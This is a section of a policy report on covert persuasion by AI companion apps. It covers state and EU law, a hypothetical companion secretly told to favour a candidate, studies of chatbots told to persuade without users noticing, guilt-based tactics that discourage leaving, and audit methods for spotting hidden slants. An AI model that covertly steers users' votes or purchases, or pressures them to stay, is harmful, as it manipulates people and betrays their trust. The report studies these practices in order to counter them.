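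Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds. New York's ban on a chatbot's opinions looks like an obvious target, although courts tend to give states more room to regulate when the aim is to protect children.

### A companion that favours a candidate

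Suppose a 35-year-old woman in New York has talked to the same AI companion for two years. Before an election for governor, the operator secretly instructs it to favour one candidate. When she says she is worried about her rent, the companion mentions that the candidate has a good housing plan. When she mentions his opponent, it sounds disappointed.

The companion complies with New York's first law because it tells her every day that it isn't human and has the required procedure for users who talk about suicide. The second law bans personal opinions and emotional appeals like the companion's, but the ban ends once the operator has checked that she is an adult. If she had refused the age check, the operator would have had to give her the restricted version, solely because it didn't know her age, and the companion couldn't lawfully have shared its opinion of either candidate.

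California law would not protect her any better. SB 243 gives adults a notice and a suicide protocol. An older state law, in force since 2019, bans deceiving people about whether they are talking to a bot in order to influence their vote, but that doesn't help someone who knows her companion is a bot. SB 1119 lets operators skip age checks if they extend the children's protections to everyone, so some adults will benefit from its limits on advertising and flattery, but it doesn't mention political opinions.

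General laws might apply to the operator in two situations. If the candidate's campaign had paid for the favourable remarks, federal or state election rules would probably require a notice saying who paid. If the operator had promised not to use conversations in this way, as Replika's privacy policy appears to, breaking the promise could count as a deceptive practice. An operator that acted on its owner's convictions and had a vaguer policy would avoid both. American companies are generally allowed to spend their own money supporting a candidate, and a law against doing so through a companion app would face a serious free-speech challenge.

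The same user would have more legal protection in Milan. The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive data, so the operator would normally need explicit consent to use hers. Since October 2025, EU rules on political advertising have also required labels that name the sponsor. Those rules would clearly cover a paid message, and arguably one the operator sent on its own behalf. The AI Act's ban is less certain to apply. A secret instruction looks deceptive and is meant to change her vote, but a regulator would have to show that it impaired her ability to decide and was likely to cause significant harm. Nobody has settled whether one changed vote is a significant harm, or whether a regulator could count the effect on an election as a whole. It would also be difficult to prove that any particular user had decided differently if the effects were as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured.

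The gap in US law is widest for an adult who knows she is talking to an AI, is in no danger of hurting herself, and hears the operator's own opinion, which no one paid it to promote, presented as her companion's.

### The blacksmith and the wealth tax

State laws differ in how they treat an AI character, such as a blacksmith in a video game, that turns players against a wealth tax. California's SB 243 exempts a video game character that sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics. If the tax is one imposed by a king in the game, the blacksmith can complain about it at any length and remain exempt. If it starts discussing a real bill in the state legislature, it loses the exemption. Even then, it is a companion only if it can meet a player's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator's main duties to an adult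 player would be to have a suicide protocol and perhaps to disclose that the character is artificial.

Hawaii's law has no exemption for games, but its definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It therefore excludes game characters that discuss only impersonal subjects, such as a blacksmith who talks about swords and taxes.

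New York's second law has no exemption for games either, and its definition seems to cover every AI character who holds a conversation. From January 2027, a publisher there can't let a minor talk to a character, even a fictional one, who suggests that he is human or alive. The blacksmith breaks that rule if he says that his back hurts, whether or not he argues against the tax. The attorney general may decide not to enforce the law against ordinary fantasy characters, and could issue regulations to clarify it. A publisher that wanted to avoid the risk could check players' ages or have a writer script the blacksmith's lines. The law wouldn't apply to a scripted blacksmith, even if he made the same case against the tax.

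## Safeguards in design, data handling and testing

Companies could adopt many protections against covert persuasion without waiting for a law. A safeguard can work by removing something the persuasion relies on, such as personal data, although a company that gave up that data could still exploit users' affection for a companion. Limits on when a companion can raise a subject, and on secret changes to its instructions, would help whether the company relied on data or affection.

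### Keeping private data out of persuasion

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that state legislators could adopt, written for three American advocacy groups. It would forbid companies to use chats to decide whether to show a user an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. Companies couldn't sell chats, and could classify a user's personality only as far as her request required. They could use personal data from outside the chat to shape a reply only if she consented and her request depended on that data.

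Under these rules, an app couldn't use a woman's dread of phoning her brother to sell her family therapy. The rules cover political persuasion less clearly, because the bill defines an advertisement as paid promotion of a brand, product or service. An operator that pushed its own views on a wealth tax wouldn't be advertising, though the limit on profiling might still restrict it. The bill also lets companies keep chats for ten years, while Replika keeps text messages for 24 months. A shorter limit would leave less data to misuse or steal, but some users would lose a shared history they value.

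Games probably need a different rule. An AI blacksmith who notices the player's new sword is using data she never typed into a chat, so the bill, read literally, would require her consent. A more practical rule would let characters respond to the current game but keep long-term play records out of sales and persuasion. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), which apply to people who build their own games, or "islands", inside Fortnite, include a small step in this direction. Developers can't vary a price according to the Epic-made outfit a player is wearing, or pretend that an offer is about to end.

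According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company uses a user's chat to choose the most relevant ad but doesn't share the chat with advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI also says ads can't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

Letting users see and delete what a system has saved protects only those who check. ChatGPT users can already do this, and under OpenAI's policy the system shouldn't save sensitive information unless asked. Yet Dash and colleagues found saved health information for 35% of the users they studied. They built a tool that warns people when a message might produce a sensitive memory and suggests another wording. More than 94% of its rewordings avoided producing one. With a companion app, though, the sensitive detail is often what the user wants to discuss, and advice about "a relative" may help her less than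 advice about her brother.

Data limits would protect privacy. Personalised wording makes an argument only slightly more persuasive, so these limits would hinder persuasion mainly by making it harder to choose whom to approach and when.

### Support without guilt

De Freitas proposes keeping what makes a companion comforting, such as availability, validation and empathy, and removing simulated distress, guilt appeals and talk of physically holding the user back. The wellness app Flourish already uses none of these tactics. However, it is run by a public benefit corporation and, as De Freitas and colleagues note, sold no premium extras when they tested it, so it had less to gain from keeping users on the app.

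Chen and Hiniker suggest that companions should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, accept a break-up gracefully and stop ending every message with a question. They drew on the experiences of 16 people and didn't test their suggestions. Developers can reduce relationship-seeking with a steering method from Kirk and colleagues. In a check with 297 people, the researchers found that the method could steadily increase or decrease this behaviour without making the model less coherent.

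Companies could also give notice before a companion's character changes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about lost companions in five Reddit communities and found that people who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. It would therefore help to tell users what will change, when, and whether the old version will return. Notice wouldn't prevent grief. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o, and people still held a vigil. But a company that had to announce every change of character would find it harder to change a companion's politics in secret.

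### Limits on advocacy and paid recommendations

Epic's rules also bar developers from using islands, the games inside Fortnite, to invite players to join or donate to a real political, religious or military organisation. One of the forbidden examples is "Join the Green Party Today". AI characters can't act as romantic partners or give mental health guidance, which rules out two kinds of conversation likely to lead to intimate disclosures. Epic set these limits early. When it released the character-making tool described in Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), developers couldn't yet publish games that used it.

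The rules leave gaps. A blacksmith character could still attack a wealth tax as long as he didn't ask the player to join or fund anything. A broader ban on campaign advocacy covers only islands that appear in Fortnite's sponsored row. All of these rules apply to outside developers, not to Epic.

OpenAI's more general principle is that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default. A version for companions might let a character answer political questions but not bring up real candidates, policies or sponsored products unprompted. This would make the character somewhat less spontaneous, and part of a companion's appeal is that it raises topics itself.

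The usual proposal for paid recommendations is to label them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a label with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people met the sponsored books | Chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
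| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade them | 61.2% |
| From the same chatbot, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade them without their noticing | 40.7% |

The labels and warning made a difference of 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Neutral descriptions made a much bigger difference. A rule that let sponsors pay for a place in a list, but not for enthusiastic descriptions from the chatbot, would therefore protect people better than a label. The stakes were low, and people may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on something like a mattress. Still, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot hid its intent.

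### Labels, warnings and lessons

Labeling a political message as AI-written does no better at reducing its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the true difference probably lies between −1.73 and 1.96. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

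Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people's views can still shift towards an argument they judge to be weak.

Companion users already know they are talking to an AI, but they may not know what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosing each of these facts to 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, and their opinions moved only 6.3 points.

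This is the strongest evidence for any protection that relies on users' own judgement. People who had read the instructions didn't leave early either, and wrote slightly more messages. However, they saw the disclosure only once, and someone who sees it every day may stop noticing it. A dishonest operator could also write a false disclosure, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

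A general warning seems to do less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who did trusted it less, but they were no less convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Perhaps people accept that a chatbot flatters others but think it is correct in their own case. The result is discouraging for companions whose influence comes from warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how the model behaves.

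Teaching people how models work is another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) made a role-playing game in which the player is a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers, and then picks the replies that a reward model would score highly. In December 2025, 274 Americans either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

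The odds of giving in were 42% lower for people who had played the game than for those who had watched the video. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the players would have. The evidence is weak because the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%, and because people met the chatbot soon after the game, when the lesson was fresh. Fewer players than viewers donated to the charity, too, and making people harder to persuade is a drawback when the appeal is honest.

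### An audit a stranger could repeat

Anyone can check whether a companion lets people leave, because the method that De Freitas and colleagues used needs no help from the company. An auditor could adapt it like this:

1. Publish the goodbye messages, the scoring rules and the app's version and settings in advance.
2. Open a new account or a fresh chat each time, so that earlier conversations can't affect the result.
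3. Have a scripted user exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye.
4. Save the companion's next reply, and repeat until there are 100.
5. Remove the app's name and have two raters separately decide whether each reply uses a listed tactic, such as guilt, restraint or a hint at something left unsaid.
6. Publish the replies, the scores and how often the raters agreed.

The raters in the original study agreed closely, but raters who don't know which app they are judging would be more convincing.

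If five of the 100 replies are manipulative, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Even if none are, the true rate could be almost 4%. A hundred goodbyes would easily distinguish an app like PolyBuzz, at 59%, from one like Chai, at 13.5%. To reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, the auditor would need more than 400 goodbyes per app.

These intervals account only for chance. An app might treat a customer of two years differently from a new one, or recognise the scripted user as a test. Auditors could reduce the first problem by keeping some test accounts active for months, and should repeat the test after major updates.

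### Finding a hidden political slant

A political slant is much harder to detect than a clingy reply to a user's goodbye, because a single remark is weak evidence of one. A companion that praises a candidate's housing plan may be following an instruction or just agreeing with the user.

Paired accounts can help auditors distinguish a companion that merely agrees with its users from one instructed to promote a candidate. Auditors could invent two users with the same job, rent and family problems, but make one left-wing and the other right-wing. The agreeable companion will favour different candidates in the two accounts, while the instructed one should push both users towards the same candidate. Because replies vary, the auditors would need many such pairs. They would also need to test the same model without the operator's instructions, since a model can lean one way without the operator having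 asked for it.

The audit would take weeks because the subject has to come up. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. If every conversation had that chance, an auditor would need 87 of them to be 95% sure of seeing the subject even once:

1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95

At two conversations a day, that is about six weeks. Scripted users could shorten the test by mentioning rent or jobs constantly, but the test might then miss an instruction that depends on memories built up slowly, or one that applies only in the last days before an election.

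Someone who could read the companion's instructions might find the same slant in an afternoon. Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs. An operator could record every change to the instructions, with the time and the approver's name, and send a copy to an outside auditor so that nobody could rewrite the record later. Publishing everything might expose trade secrets and help people get round safety rules. Confidential access would avoid those risks, but users would have to trust the auditor. Neither approach would reveal a slant that came from training, so auditors would still need to test what the companion says.

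Users can supply evidence as well. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used their GDPR rights to get copies of their ChatGPT histories and then donated them to researchers. Real histories contain months of detail that invented accounts lack, but donors have to let strangers read their private conversations.

### Objections to the safeguards

Adults might reasonably object to anyone else deciding how affectionate or jealous their companion is. For people who knowingly choose such a character, an easy way to leave is probably a sufficient safeguard. The objection is much weaker against disclosing instructions, because nobody can consent to a campaign they don't know about. Disclosure also leaves people free to be persuaded, and many of those who read the chatbot's instructions still were.

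The risk to lonely people is more serious. *Digital Companionship* reports that Replika users described relief from loneliness and anxiety, although about a third of the study's Replika and ChatGPT users also reported negative consequences, such as shame. A colder companion might reduce that relief. De Freitas's proposal would keep the warmth, and the experiments on loneliness suggest that people benefit mainly from feeling heard, which a companion can provide without pleading with them. But no long trial seems to have compared lonely people's experience of a companion with and without such pleas.

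Even a justified change can hurt users if it is abrupt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s necessary, yet quote users who found it "absolute hell". Where the danger isn't urgent, a company could apply the change to new users first and give existing ones time to adjust.

Age checks can create a new privacy problem. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that adults would have to hand over identifying information and lose their anonymity. This matters especially for companion apps. The Muah.AI breach would have been even worse if the file had linked users' sexual prompts to their passports. A company could avoid the checks by giving everyone the safer settings, but then adults who want other settings couldn't have them. Alternatively, a separate service could confirm that a user is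 over 18 without passing on her name, though she would have to trust that service with her documents.

Reason Foundation also warns that detailed design rules would keep products in their current form. A limit on how often apps manipulate users who say goodbye, checked by audit, would give designers more freedom than a list of approved features.

Limits on political speech could also damage fiction. The McDonald's Videogame would be pointless without its politics, and a war game may need a character who hates the war. Epic can make exceptions for educational, scientific, artistic or historical work, but then one company decides what qualifies. A narrower rule could let characters argue for anything within a story, but require the publisher to name any sponsor and bar it from using a player's private records to choose the argument. Critics can play a scripted game and object to the same story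 everyone else sees, but they would also need to see an AI character's instructions, because it may tell each player something different.
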